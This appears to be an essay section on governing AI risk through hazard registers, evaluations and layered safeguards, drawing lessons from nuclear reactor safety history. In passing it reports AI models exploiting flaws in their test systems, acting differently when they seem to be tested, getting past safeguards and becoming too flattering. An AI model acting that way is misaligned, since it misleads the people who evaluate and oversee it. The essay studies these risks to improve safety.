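### Whether to agree early

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become hard to change.

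Supporters of early agreement want experts to agree on hazards while systems are still easy to change. Koessler and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 94% agreed that companies developing artificial general intelligence should assess risks before training a model. The survey shows that the idea is popular but doesn't test whether it works. Still, some decisions are clearly much easier to make before training, such as which data on dangerous viruses to leave out and how to isolate the computers used for tests.

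The nuclear record gives this side some support. Rasmussen's team found that a check valve problem was the largest contributor to the chance of a meltdown in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. Apollo's planners had similarly enlarged the lunar lander's tanks while the lander was still being designed. But an early finding helps only if someone acts on it, as Three Mile Island shows.

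Critics of early agreement worry that it fixes the categories too soon, and something like this happened after the 1966 discovery. An AEC task force endorsed industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. The AEC then shifted its safety research away from the behaviour of molten cores and towards tests of emergency cooling. An industry group argued that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". When a core did melt 12 years later, engineers had less research to draw on than they could have had.

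The critics also worry that experts give speculative risks the wrong weight. Nuclear experts erred in both directions. They concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which Rasmussen's team found to be less important than people had thought, and paid too little attention to small leaks. General Electric had warned in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps. But it also put the chance of a shutdown failure below 1 in 400 trillion, so a panel could not have got both questions right just by deciding how much to trust the company.

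AI developers have probably made both mistakes too. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model, partly because it feared people would use it to produce fake news. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Five years later, OpenAI's o1 model exploited a flaw in its test system, and OpenAI judged this benign. Much more capable agents later did something similar, with serious results.

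Another objection, made in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how companies and governments divide their budgets.

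These cases suggest that an early list of hazards is much safer as a minimum for research than as a limit on it. If experts wrongly include a hazard, they waste some effort, but the research will probably reveal the mistake. In the case of GPT-2, the result was a nine-month delay. Wrongly excluding a hazard is worse because it may stop the research that would have revealed the mistake, as the AEC did with molten cores.

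### Remedies for an incomplete list

Most registers have review dates, but a new ability is often a better reason to reopen one. The danger recognised in 1966 arose because reactors had grown larger, so reopening the analysis at each big increase in power might have revealed it sooner. An AI developer could similarly review its register when its agents can first work unattended for a day, or when they gain a new way to send messages.

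Such a rule works only if testers notice the ability. Ziosi and colleagues warn that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a test with one attempt will probably miss the ability, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of success. Developers should therefore set the trigger well below the level that worries them.

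They also need a fixed baseline. Some developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. If each model adds 20% to the risk of the one before, each increase may look acceptable, but the risk doubles after four models.

A panel can also record hazards that only a minority of its members take seriously. Lewis and colleagues did this for von Hippel, whose disagreement appears in short footnotes beside the conclusions he rejected. A minority entry would be more useful if it also stated what evidence would support it and who should look for that evidence. If nobody is responsible for the entry, it could easily be neglected, as the engineer's warning after Davis-Besse was.

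Open-ended testing may reveal hazards that nobody proposed. Testers give a model varied tasks and read what it does, rather than checking only for behaviour on a list. But they can miss rare behaviour because they run the model far fewer times than customers will. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 runs, 10,000 test runs have less than a 10% chance of showing it. If customers then run the model ten million times a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Testers also have to recognise the behaviour as dangerous, and some models act differently when they appear to be in a test.

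Developers therefore need to keep looking for hazards after release. In 1979, following the 1978 review, the NRC began a programme that examines mishaps at working reactors. For each one, analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given the failures that had occurred. A minor event can then reveal a serious weakness. An AI company could do the same whenever an agent got past one safeguard, by checking how many others remained to prevent real harm.

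Finally, some safeguards work even if nobody has named the hazard. In the late 1940s, an AEC committee admitted that it knew too little about reactor accidents and asked for distance instead:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts needed five miles of empty land around it. That distance would protect people from many accidents the committee had not imagined, but it soon became impractical. A large modern reactor produces about three million kilowatts of heat and would need 17 miles. Regulators came to rely instead on containment buildings and emergency cooling, which take less land but depend more on knowing what might go wrong.

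After Fukushima, the NRC returned to the broader approach. In 2012, it ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all their usual power after any extreme natural event. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators in protected places and can call for more from two national depots.

Several barriers help only if no single event can defeat them all. *Safety goals for seismic and tsunami risks* (Saji, 2014) describes a "cliff edge" at Fukushima, where the consequences became far worse once the tsunami exceeded the height the plant was designed for. In the 1960s, the AEC adviser Clifford Beck argued for "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". For an AI agent, these defenses might be a test network with no physical connection to the internet, passwords that expire within minutes, and a person who can cut the power. Using a second copy of the same model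 to monitor the first would add much less, because the same failure could affect both.

Isolation doesn't help once a company has released a model to the public. A company can release a model to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became too flattering. Withdrawal doesn't work once people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't take back the copies. It also works badly for slow harms such as overreliance, which people may notice only once they can't easily do without the model.
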